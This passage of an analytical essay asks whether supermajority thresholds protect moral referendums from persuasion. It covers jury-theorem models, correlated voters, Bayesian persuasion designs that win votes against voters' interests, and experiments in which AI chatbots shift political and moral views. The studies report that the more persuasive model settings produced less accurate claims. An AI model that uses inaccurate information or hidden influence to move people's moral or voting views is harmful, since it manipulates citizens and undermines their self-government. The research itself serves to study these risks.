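A more realistic assumption is that voters are not equally good at recognising good and bad new norms. For example, 60 percent of voters might support a new norm if it is right and 48 percent if it is wrong, perhaps because an attractive campaign works in both cases. A vote in favour then multiplies the odds that the norm is right by 0.60/0.48, or 1.25, and a vote against multiplies them by 0.40/0.52, or about 0.77. A vote against is slightly stronger evidence, so in a large electorate the result supports the norm only if more than about 54 percent vote for it, and a 51 percent majority would be evidence that the norm is wrong.

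This is the best argument from evidence for a proportional threshold, and it fits the worry about persuasion. But the adjustment can also lower the threshold. If habit holds voters back, so that 52 percent support the new norm when it is right and 40 percent when it is wrong, the break-even point is about 46 percent, and even a narrow defeat can be evidence for change. The status quo bias that Bostrom and Ord describe would have this effect. To choose a threshold on these grounds, a society would need to know how often its voters accept bad norms and reject good ones, and to expect those rates to stay the same across questions.

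### Voters who follow the same sources

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another's ballots, but it doesn't make their votes independent as the theorem requires. People who read the same report may make the same mistake without meeting. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) names advertising and opinion leaders as causes of this dependence, since many voters respond to one message.

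Suppose 100 voters are split evenly among five newspapers and vote as their newspaper recommends. Each newspaper independently backs the right side 60 percent of the time. A vote of 60 to 40 means that three newspapers supported the new norm and two opposed it, so the probability that the norm is right is 0.60, the same as if a single newspaper had endorsed it. Wrongly treating the voters as independent would give 0.9997. Even a unanimous vote would raise the probability to only 0.88.

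Now suppose one newspaper has 60 readers and the other four have 10 each. The same 60 to 40 result could mean that one newspaper supported the norm and four opposed it. In that case, the probability that the norm is right is only 0.23, because the vote share mostly measures the size of the newspapers' audiences.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies by chance. If the average correlation between two votes is γ, *n* voters are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent ones. If 100 voters each follow one of five equally popular newspapers, the average correlation is 19/99, and the group is worth five independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and adding more barely raises that number.

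Such correlations can arise even when voters follow a leader only some of the time. In a common model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. Karge's *Bridging Dependence* (2026) translates this model into standard measures of correlation. In the simplest case, where the leader is exactly as reliable as everyone else, the correlation is the square of the probability of copying. If voters copy the leader 30% of the time, the correlation is 0.09, and a million of them are worth about eleven independent voters. Shared reliance on AI advice could have the same effect. In a simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a mild correlation made it about 10,000 times more likely that fourteen advisers would all be wrong.

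Dependence between voters isn't always harmful. Voters may do better by following a better-informed leader than by judging alone, and discussion can improve people's judgement even as it makes their opinions more alike. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that large electorates can still be highly reliable if the average covariance between voters, which measures how much their errors tend to coincide, becomes small as the electorate grows. This can happen in a social network that isn't too densely connected, or after discussions that no individual dominates. An electorate with many separate sources of information therefore gives better evidence than one with few, even if its majorities are smaller.

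### Whether a threshold can correct a shared mistake

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) argue that adding jurors can't correct for misleading evidence that they all share. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, every juror may draw the same wrong conclusion. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to give the best interpretation of the evidence, but the evidence may be misleading. If it misleads one time in five, the majority can't be right more than four times in five. In some cases, even a unanimous verdict from an enormous jury can't establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

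A higher threshold doesn't help distinguish norms backed by sound evidence from norms backed by misleading evidence. Suppose the evidence voters share favours a new norm, and each voter has a 62 percent chance of reading it correctly. About 62 percent of a large electorate will support the norm, whether the evidence is sound or misleading. In either case, the norm will pass under a 60 percent rule and fail under a 65 percent rule.

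A supermajority threshold can help if misleading evidence convinces fewer people than sound evidence does. Dietrich and List allow some bodies of evidence to be easier to interpret than others. If sound evidence for a new norm wins 62 percent of voters and misleading evidence wins 56 percent, a 60 percent rule adopts the norm only when the evidence is sound. Supporters of a high threshold hope for this pattern, and it may describe honest confusion quite well. But a skilled persuader tries to make the misleading case as clear and compelling as a sound one. If the misleading case wins 66 percent and the sound one still wins 62, a 65 percent rule passes the misleading case and blocks the sound one.

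Very large majorities can even be a warning sign. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models witnesses who try to pick a suspect out of a police line-up. Each witness picks the suspect 52 percent of the time if he is guilty and 13 percent of the time if he is innocent. But one line-up in a hundred is badly run, and witnesses then pick him 90 percent of the time whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the suspect is about 94 percent likely to be guilty when three out of three witnesses pick him, but only about 59 percent likely when ten out of ten do, because that much agreement is more likely to come from a badly run line-up than from a properly run one.

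Gunn and colleagues find the same reasoning in ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn. They suggest that decision rules may need an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. An upper limit would be a bad idea for moral norms because it would disqualify a ban on slavery if too many people supported it. But near-unanimity should reassure people less if everyone has heard the same campaign.

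### Jurors who allow for the rule

In the calculations so far, everyone votes for the answer they think is correct, whatever the threshold. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that a demanding rule can change how people vote, even if they all want the right verdict. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict. A juror who leans towards innocence may reason that, if her vote matters, the eleven others must have seen signs of guilt. Suppose each juror's private impression is right 60 percent of the time and the others vote according to theirs. There would then be eleven impressions of guilt and one of innocence, a lead of ten. By the formula above, guilt is 98 percent likely, so she votes to convict.

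If everyone reasons this way, a guilty vote becomes weaker evidence. In the model's equilibrium, no juror can improve the verdict by voting differently. In this example, jurors who lean towards innocence vote guilty about 83 percent of the time. The table assumes twelve jurors, even odds of guilt beforehand, and a willingness to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not.

| Rule and way of voting | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
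|---|---|---|
| Seven votes to convict, honest voting | 16% | 33% |
| Unanimity, honest voting | 0.002% | 99.8% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 28% | 57% |

Strategic voting makes unanimity worse than a simple majority at both convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. The error rates depend on how sure jurors want to be before convicting. If they want to be 90 percent sure, unanimity convicts about one innocent defendant in 1,200 but acquits more than 98 percent of the guilty. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also show that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls one version of this the "Jury Paradox", in which the risk of a wrongful conviction under unanimity never falls to zero, however many jurors there are.

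A 60 percent rule avoids the paradox, because under any fixed threshold short of unanimity, strategic voters make fewer mistakes as their number grows. They do so because voters who know that the rule favours the old norm offset this by voting for the new one on weaker grounds than they otherwise would. This removes the problem of good norms falling short of 60 percent, but a 60 percent vote then no longer means that 60 percent of voters privately think the norm is right.

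In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), Peter Coughlan replies that real juries can talk before they vote, and that a split jury can lead to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. If the model includes either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under some conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen grants that discussion is important, since the voting rule no longer matters if jurors share everything they know. He also describes the model as abstract mathematics, not an account of how people actually reason.

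The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people may be unable to work out such strategies, or may want to vote for what they believe. In a national referendum, one vote is so unlikely to decide the result that even a slight preference for voting honestly should outweigh any reason to vote strategically. The finding is therefore more relevant to committees and legislatures than to mass votes on moral questions.

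### When voters are more often wrong than right

Condorcet doubted that competence always stays above one half. In a passage that List quotes, he warns that a very large assembly will combine ignorance with prejudice on many questions, so that each member is more likely to be wrong than right. A persuader could have the same effect. Moving two voters in every hundred from the right answer to the wrong one lowers average competence from 0.51 to 0.49. A larger lead then makes the majority less likely to be right. Starting from even odds, a 51 to 49 vote among 100 people leaves a 48 percent chance that the majority is right, and a 60 to 40 vote leaves only 31 percent.

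For a large electorate of independent voters, the effect of a 60 percent rule depends on how competent they are:

| Average competence | If the new norm is right | If the new norm is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 65% support it; passes under both rules | 35% support it; fails under both rules |
| 0.55 | 55% support it; passes only by simple majority | 45% support it; fails under both rules |
| 0.45 | 45% support it; fails under both rules | 55% support it; passes only by simple majority |
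| 0.35 | 35% support it; fails under both rules | 65% support it; passes under both rules |

The 60 percent rule stops a mildly misled electorate, with competence between 0.4 and 0.5, from adopting a bad norm. But it also blocks a good norm when competence is between 0.5 and 0.6, and it fails to stop a bad one when competence is below 0.4. Voters can't tell from the tally which case they are in, because the model predicts 65 percent support for a new norm both when a competent electorate votes on a good norm and when a badly misled one votes on a bad norm.

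## How a persuader adapts when the threshold rises

In the jury model, voters are equally likely to be wrong whatever the threshold. But a persuader who needs 60 votes may have to find better evidence, or put together a different group of supporters, than one who needs 51. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, find that a higher threshold often makes the persuader tell voters more.

### How to win every time under simple majority

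In their model, *n* voters choose between a proposal and the status quo without knowing some fact that determines who would gain. They all start with the same beliefs about how likely each possibility is. A politician who wants the proposal to pass, whatever the fact turns out to be, designs a public test, such as a pilot scheme. She can't falsify the result, but she decides how much the test can reveal. The voters know how she designed it, see the result and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing so. Each voter then votes yes unless she expects the proposal to leave her worse off, and it passes if at least *k* of them vote yes.

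One of their examples has three voters, A, B and C. We can give it some moral content by making the proposal a new principle for allocating donor organs that would favour one of three groups of patients over the other two. Each voter belongs to a different group. The three possible facts, *a*, *b* and *c*, are equally likely.

| Voter | Payoff if *a* is true | Payoff if *b* is true | Payoff if *c* is true |
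|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

The proposal fails if the politician runs no test, because each voter expects a payoff of (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.3, and votes no. It also fails if she runs a test that reveals exactly who would gain, because the two losers vote no.

But she can design a test that identifies one losing group and reveals nothing else. If *a* is true, the test identifies B's group or C's group with equal probability. If it identifies C's group, the voters learn that *c* is false and that *a* and *b* are equally likely. A's expected payoff is then (1.1 − 1)/2, or 0.05, and so is B's. They vote yes, C votes no, and the proposal passes. If the test identifies A's or B's group instead, the other two voters form the majority, so the politician wins every time.

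Before the test, each voter has a two in three chance of being in the winning pair, where her expected gain is 0.05, and a one in three chance of being the one who votes no and loses 1. Overall she expects to lose 0.3, the same as if the voters had adopted the proposal blindly. All three would be better off without the test, even though nobody lied to them and each reasoned correctly.

When *k* is three, the persuader needs all three votes. Whichever fact is true, the voters' payoffs add up to 1.1 − 2, or −0.9. Their expected payoffs therefore also add up to −0.9 after any test result, so at least one voter expects to lose and votes no. Since no test can win all three votes, the old principle stays in place and each voter gets 0 instead of −0.3.

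### When a higher bar improves the evidence

In the organ example, unanimity protects the voters by making the proposal impossible to pass. A higher threshold can also protect them in a more attractive way. Suppose 100 voters are considering a new norm that is either good or harmful, and all of them think it has a 30 percent chance of being good. They differ in how sure they need to be to support it. Voter 1 needs it to be at least 1 percent likely to be good, voter 2 at least 2 percent, and so on up to voter 100, who has to be certain. At first, 30 of them support it.

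The persuader's best test always gives a favourable result if the norm is good, and sometimes gives one if it is harmful. To win 60 votes, she needs a norm with a favourable result to be at least 60 percent likely to be good. Out of 100 such norms, 30 are good and get favourable results. She can let 20 of the 70 harmful ones get them too, because 30 of the 50 norms with favourable results, or 60 percent, would still be good. If any more harmful norms got favourable results, voter 60 would vote no.

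| Votes needed, out of 100 | Good norms that pass | Harmful norms that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 41% |
| 60 | 100% | 29% |
| 67 | 100% | 21% |
| 75 | 100% | 14% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |

A 60 percent rule often blocks good norms in the jury model, but it blocks none here because the persuader responds to the higher threshold with evidence strong enough to meet it. Under unanimity, she has to reveal the truth.

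Alonso and Câmara prove several general results, in which "weakly prefer" means to prefer or be indifferent:

- Under any rule short of unanimity, at most *k* − 1 voters are better off with the persuader's test than with no test. With an odd number of voters and simple majority rule, a majority is therefore never better off, and may be worse off. Under unanimity, nobody is worse off.
- Suppose that the number of voters is odd, that a simple majority would reject the proposal without persuasion, and that all voters rank the possible facts in the same order, from least to most favourable to the proposal. A majority then weakly prefers any supermajority rule to simple majority.
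- If voters rank the facts alike and would also agree on how to vote once they knew the truth, every voter weakly prefers each threshold to the one below it, and so weakly prefers unanimity to every other rule.

No more than *k* − 1 voters gain. If *k* voters did, the persuader could make her test a little less informative, pass the proposal more often and still keep all their votes, so the original test wouldn't have been her best.

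Voters may agree on which cases are more favourable to a proposal but disagree about how favourable a case must be for them to accept it. As the threshold rises, the proposal passes only in more favourable cases. A voter welcomes this while it blocks the proposal in cases where she would reject it if she knew the truth, but not once it also blocks the proposal in cases where she would accept it. If all voters would agree once informed, the persuader ensures that the proposal passes in every case where they would accept it, so a higher threshold blocks it only in cases where they would all reject it.

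Voters who agree on when to approve a proposal can still be harmed by persuasion under simple majority rule. In an example from Alonso and Câmara's *On-Line Appendix*, three voters would each pay the same tax for a new overpass. All of them would approve it if they knew it would improve traffic moderately or greatly, but they differ in how much more they value a great improvement. The persuader uses this difference to win over one pair of voters with one test result and a different pair with another. Two of the three end up worse off than if she had kept quiet, and all three would prefer a unanimity rule.

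In principle, voters could do even better by promising to reject any proposal that lacks full evidence and deciding the rest by simple majority. Alonso and Câmara doubt that voters would keep this promise, because a majority wants to accept a proposal once partial evidence favours it. A numerical threshold is easier to enforce than a standard of evidence.

### How well the model fits moral disputes

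The persuader has a reason to improve her evidence only if better evidence can win the votes she needs. Suppose 45 of 100 voters oppose the norm whatever the evidence shows. Under simple majority rule, she can still try to convince the other 55. Under a 60 percent rule she can't succeed, so she has no reason to look for better evidence, and good norms fail along with harmful ones. Many people on both sides of the abortion dispute are similarly unmoved by evidence.

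The result about majorities preferring supermajority rules also assumes that a majority would reject the proposal without persuasion. Alonso and Câmara point out that a majority that already supports the proposal may prefer simple majority rule if requiring unanimity would make approval too unlikely. A higher threshold may therefore help voters whom a persuader has yet to win over, but frustrate voters who have their own good reasons for wanting change.

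In moral disputes, people often disagree about which facts would count in a norm's favour. Most opponents of legalising abortion see evidence that it would make abortion more common as a reason against it, while some supporters may see the same evidence as a sign of unmet need. Alonso and Câmara give an example in which five voters would all vote the same way if they knew the truth, but rank the unfavourable facts differently. Three of the five strictly prefer a simple majority rule, which requires three votes, to a rule requiring four, although a majority still weakly prefers unanimity to simple majority. Raising the threshold above a simple majority without requiring unanimity can therefore make most voters worse off.

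The result that everyone prefers unanimity can also fail if people start with different beliefs, as they usually do in moral disputes. The persuader can then let a norm pass in a case where it would be very bad for the voters, because the voters think that case is too unlikely to worry about.

Bayesian voters discount a test's results according to who designed it. Suppose instead that voters take every favourable report as proof that the norm is good, and that the persuader issues one whether or not it is. All 100 then vote yes, and the norm passes whether the rule requires 60 percent or unanimity. So a higher threshold forces a persuader to improve her evidence only if voters can tell good evidence from bad. Finding out how often they can requires experiments on real people.

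Public tests also answer only part of a moral question. France's experimental abortion law of 1974 came close to being such a test, since legislators had several years of results before they confirmed it. They could learn from those results how many women used the law and what happened to their health, but not whether a fetus has a right to life. If voters disagree mainly about that, the persuader has no decisive test to offer at any threshold.

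Instead of using a formal test, the persuader can show what she knows to a public figure with well-known views, who then advises the voters. According to Alonso and Câmara, the right endorser can serve her as well as the best test, and the best choice is someone who favours the proposal less than she does but more than the voters do. If voters rank the facts the same way, she needs a more sceptical endorser when the threshold is higher. A campaign that could win 51 votes with a sympathetic doctor might need a more sceptical one to win 60.

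*Persuading Voters* assumes that the persuader knows every voter's preferences. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) instead gives each voter a private standard for supporting the proposal. The persuader still provides more information as *k* rises, provided that everyone sees the same evidence and the standards are drawn independently from the same distribution, which roughly has to have a single smooth peak. This makes the main finding considerably more plausible for a large electorate.

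The assumption that the persuader can't hide or distort a result is harder to defend. Du, Li and Xu (2026), in *Going Public*, study a committee chair who chooses a test publicly but sees the result privately and may misreport it. Once she decides to make a proposal, she wants as many votes as possible, so she sends each member the message most likely to win him over. The members expect this, so private messages give them no useful information beyond the fact that she made the proposal. They never get her a better outcome than a public statement would. If payoffs depend linearly on the unknown fact, a public statement can do better only when two members each share some interests with her but are in conflict with each other. She can then gain the trust of one by publicly siding with him. The paper contrasts this with earlier work, in which private messages are better for a persuader who can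 commit to reporting honestly.

Voters who distrust an expert can still be harmed by the expert's advice. In Schnakenberg's *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, an expert whose statements nobody can verify may still persuade voters to pass or reject a proposal, even when all or most of them would do better with no information. Schnakenberg (2015) shows that every voting rule that allows preference cycles also allows an expert to make all voters worse off on average. Caplin and Nalebuff's 64 percent rule is meant to prevent such cycles, so it might also help protect voters from persuasion, but only where opinion meets their conditions.

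Finally, real campaigns usually have opponents. In the organ example, the politician wins under simple majority rule by revealing one loser and hiding the other. If a rival publishes the whole truth, both losers vote no and the proposal fails even under simple majority rule. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) finds that someone who hears from competing persuaders can get them to report truthfully by choosing in advance how to respond to their reports, sometimes partly at random. An electorate has less freedom to do this, because its response is a count of votes against a fixed threshold. Still, protecting honest rivals may be as effective against a manipulative campaign as raising the threshold.

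### Private messages in a large election

Heese and Lauermann (2025), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about a persuader who can send different messages to different voters. In their model, each voter has some information of her own about which of two options is better. Some voters are committed to one option whatever the facts, while the rest want to follow the evidence. Without a persuader, a large electorate almost certainly chooses as it would if everyone knew the truth. But a persuader who adds private messages can bring about any result she likes, including the opposite choice.

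With 2,001 voters, the design for reversing the result would work as follows. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the persuader sends every voter a true message about which option is better. In the remaining case, each voter has a one in a million chance of receiving a false message and otherwise receives one with no information. The voters know how the design works.

A voter who receives a message favouring the new norm considers the case in which her vote decides the result. The vote would be lopsided if everyone received true messages, but closer if the messages were empty and people relied on their own information. So if her vote is decisive, nearly everyone else probably received an empty message, and hers is one of the rare false ones. She therefore votes against the norm. But the messages are nearly always true, and when the other uncommitted voters reason the same way, the electorate chooses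 the wrong option.

Heese and Lauermann show that the same messages work under supermajority rules, and that the persuader doesn't need to know the threshold. This holds unless the threshold is so low or so high that committed voters alone decide the outcome. If 20 percent of voters always support the new norm and 25 percent always oppose it, the result covers every threshold between 20 and 75 percent, including 60 percent and two thirds. It doesn't cover unanimity, because a single committed opponent can defeat the norm.

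This means a 60 percent rule is not guaranteed to make persuaders more informative, but it doesn't show that such manipulation would usually succeed. The manipulation succeeds in one equilibrium, and Heese and Lauermann prove that the same messages also allow another, in which the electorate chooses as if it knew the truth. They think the manipulated equilibrium is plausible because voters need to know less about one another to sustain it, and because it persists when voters are slightly wrong about what others will do.

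Their numerical examples show that the method can work with a small electorate and when some voters aren't strategic. In one example, eleven voters choose the persuader's option 93 percent of the time. In another, 40 percent of 199 voters just follow their own information, and the manipulation still almost always works. But the other 60 percent have to vote strategically, so the result, like the one about strategic jurors, is more worrying for committees and company boards than for national referendums.

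The messages also have to be private. If everyone sees the same message, a large electorate in this model still makes the fully informed choice. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) finds, in a different model, that targeted ads lose their advantage over public disclosure once voters can see one another's ads. A public record of every campaign message might therefore help under any voting rule.

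Leaving voters to share messages among themselves is a less reliable check on persuasion. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (2025) models a persuader who needs a certain number of votes from people who exchange information through a network. Adding links between voters can make them more likely to choose an outcome they would reject if fully informed. Partial sharing can help the persuader by carrying her message to the people whose votes she needs.

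### The persuader who wants the norm to fail

The politician in Alonso and Câmara's model wants change, but they note that swapping the labels of the two options gives the case of a persuader who wants to keep the old norm. If a new norm needs *k* votes out of *n*, this persuader needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes against it, so each vote added to the threshold reduces the number needed to block by one. With 100 voters, blocking takes 50 opponents under simple majority rule, 41 under a 60 percent rule and only one under unanimity.

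The blocking persuader's evidence can also be worse. The same 100 voters need to be anywhere from 1 to 100 percent sure that the norm is good before they support it. If they start out 80 percent sure, it would pass under any threshold up to 80. She designs a test that always gives an unfavourable result if the norm is harmful. If the norm is good, the test gives that result as often as it can while still convincing enough voters to block the norm. We now assume that voters who are exactly undecided side with her.

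Under a 60 percent rule, an unfavourable result only has to lower the probability that the norm is good to 60 percent. Out of 100 such norms, 20 are harmful and get unfavourable results, so the persuader can also give unfavourable results to 30 of the 80 good ones.

| Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Harmful norms blocked | Good norms blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 100% | 26% |
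| 60 | 41 | 100% | 38% |
| 67 | 34 | 100% | 51% |
| 75 | 26 | 100% | 75% |

A higher threshold means that a persuader who wants change has to reveal more, while one who wants to prevent it can reveal less. Raising the threshold from 51 to 75 cuts the share of harmful norms that the first persuader gets through from 41 to 14 percent, but raises the share of good norms that the second one stops from 26 to 75 percent. These results assume different starting beliefs, so they don't show which effect is larger overall. That depends on which kind of persuader a society faces more often and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

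A persuader trying to block a change also has an easier coalition to build. Sixty supporters have to accept the same text, but the 41 opponents needed to block it can object for different reasons. Some may think the norm goes too far, and others that it doesn't go far enough.

Reversing the organ example shows how much the threshold matters. In the reversed case, the new principle would make one of the three groups lose 1.1 and the other two gain 1 each. Each group expects to gain (2 − 1.1)/3, or 0.3, so without persuasion all three vote yes. Under simple majority rule, an opponent can design a test that identifies one group certain to gain. The other two groups then expect (1 − 1.1)/2, or −0.05, each and vote no. The proposal fails every time, and every group misses out on an expected gain of 0.3.

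An honest rival can defeat this opponent by revealing which group would lose, because the two winners then vote yes and the proposal passes. Under unanimity, the same disclosure defeats the proposal because the loser has a veto, so the opponent can tell the truth and no longer needs a clever test.

A persuader may also want to pass a norm now and reverse it later. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that can move public opinion before a series of majority votes but doesn't know what it will want next time. Keeping opinion close to an even split helps the elite because a small push can then change the result. The model predicts that opinion will reach that split faster as AI makes persuasion cheaper. A supermajority rule for both adoption and repeal would make this strategy more expensive, because reversing a result would take a much larger shift in opinion.

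## How far AI persuasion moves moral opinion, and whether a 60 percent rule would stop it

In theory, a higher threshold can force a persuader to offer better evidence, but only if voters can tell good evidence from bad. People seem to be poor at this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the claims that AI and human persuaders made in online conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up. False claims were also associated with about as much opinion change as true ones.

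A society therefore can't count on a 60 percent rule to improve the evidence voters hear. The rule can still help if AI persuaders can't win 60 percent of the vote. Whether they can depends on how many voters talk with an AI, how far a conversation moves them, and how long the effect lasts.

### Conversations about policies and candidates

The experiment closest to a vote on a moral norm concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked 501 people to rate the measure from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes) and explain their view. Participants then talked to an AI, whose arguments depended partly on their initial rating.

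| Initial rating | People | Comparison | Effect on the rating | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 99 | AI arguing for yes, against a control conversation | +14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| 20 to 80 | 193 | AI arguing for yes, against AI arguing for no | 22.7 apart | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Above 80 | 209 | AI arguing for no, against a control conversation | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 |

The AI moved people in both directions. It seems to have moved opponents further than supporters, but the two groups were small and the intervals overlap. The 22.7 points in the middle group combine the effects of persuasion in opposite directions, and without a control group we can't tell how much each contributed. The conversations also changed views on drug legalisation in general by roughly 4 to 9 points, but had no clear effect on views about cannabis.

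Opinions of candidates for high office were harder to shift. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, those who talked to a pro-Trump AI ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked to a pro-Harris one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The corresponding gap was about 10 points in both Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), where the researchers used versions of GPT and DeepSeek, plus Llama in Canada. When they told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank by more than half in both countries. Few people have argued about psychedelics as often as about Trump, so opinion on a moral question that is new to voters may move more like opinion on the ballot measure.

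Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so real campaigns might have different effects. In the presidential experiment, however, Lin and colleagues told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral, and explained in a debriefing that it had been instructed to persuade them.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* the same month. They ran three experiments in Britain with a combined sample of 76,977, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved their ratings 11.8 points further than those of a control group. GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 points further and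 Grok-3 9.1.

Tailoring messages to each voter, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The most persuasive instruction was to supply plenty of information. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

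In the experiments with human rivals, which began in October 2025, participants discussed one of ten British policies with an AI or a person. The AI models, all versions of Claude, GPT, Grok or Gemini, moved opinion by 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Champion debaters moved it by 8.3 points and ordinary people by 4.7. Professional canvassers, tested separately, moved it by 6.9. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage apparently came from the number of claims it could fit into a conversation.

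Some evidence suggests that the differences between methods are smaller than the *Science* experiments found. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), a team led by the political scientist Lisa Argyle found that neither customised messages nor AI conversations did better than a single basic argument. In the *Science* experiments, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. That message still moved opinion by 6 or 7 points, so even if conversations have no advantage, as Argyle's team found, a persuader who can only get voters to read something can still move opinion.

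### Experiments on moral judgement itself

Two smaller studies tested whether AI can change people's moral outlook, which could affect their votes on many norms at once. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and one that argued from outcomes, such as saving the most lives. The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

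People moved towards the outlook of whichever chatbot they had talked to. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) in rule-based thinking and 0.98 in outcome-based thinking. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects, but they come from about 60 people per chatbot, each of whom had 20 discussions. The gaps are also between groups that talked to opposing chatbots, so they overstate how far one chatbot could move people compared with no persuasion.

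The second study bears more directly on voting. After similar conversations, 274 Americans, including a control group, rated 11 policies that neither chatbot had mentioned. The rule-based chatbot made people's thinking more rule-based, and this shift was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the policies, which included abortion rights, assisted dying, compulsory vaccination and the death penalty. The outcome-based chatbot also changed people's thinking, but that change had no clear effect on their support for any policy.

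Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules are more wary of actively doing wrong than of letting a wrong continue, and so prefer to leave the law alone. If so, a widely used chatbot with a rule-based outlook could make voters favour the status quo without anyone running a campaign, and a supermajority rule would add to the status quo's advantage. The evidence that outlook affects policy views is weaker than the evidence that chatbots change outlook, because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random but only observed a correlation between outlook and policy views.

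In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with one that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

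On average, ratings that the chatbot tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.1, and were at 7.0 after two weeks. Ratings of the other acts stayed the same. Participants found both chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

Teng and colleagues report effects of between 0.7 and 2.3 standard deviations, but these compare each person's ratings with their own earlier ones, which can make a modest change look large. The larger figures come from the 26 people who had rated some acts below 5, while the drop from 7.5 to 7.1 is less than half a point. Unusually low or high ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again. The researchers say further checks ruled this out, but the risk is especially high in a study where the first rating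 determines the direction of persuasion.

Companies have since released stronger models than any used in these experiments, so the figures reflect what AI could do by early 2026 and may understate what it can do now.

### How much of the effect lasts

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, moral ratings | Two weeks | All of it |
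| Lyu and colleagues, moral outlook | Two weeks | About 60 to 75 percent |
| Lin and colleagues, US presidential candidates | Over a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o on British policies | One month | 36 to 42 percent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, newer models on British policies | Five to ten months | 14 percent |

The moral experiments had the most lasting effects, but they had the smallest samples and the shortest waits before follow-up. Participants also judged the same cases each time and may have remembered their answers. The figure of a third for the US experiment is also uncertain. It would be a quarter if everyone who skipped the follow-up survey had gone back to their old view. At follow-up, the gap in candidate preference between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

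In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, 2,782 of the participants who had discussed British policies rated them again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

*Nature*'s commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, presents the third of the shift that lasted as evidence against critics who assumed such shifts would be volatile and inconsequential. The two thirds that disappeared matter at least as much for designing a waiting period.

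### How many voters AI reaches

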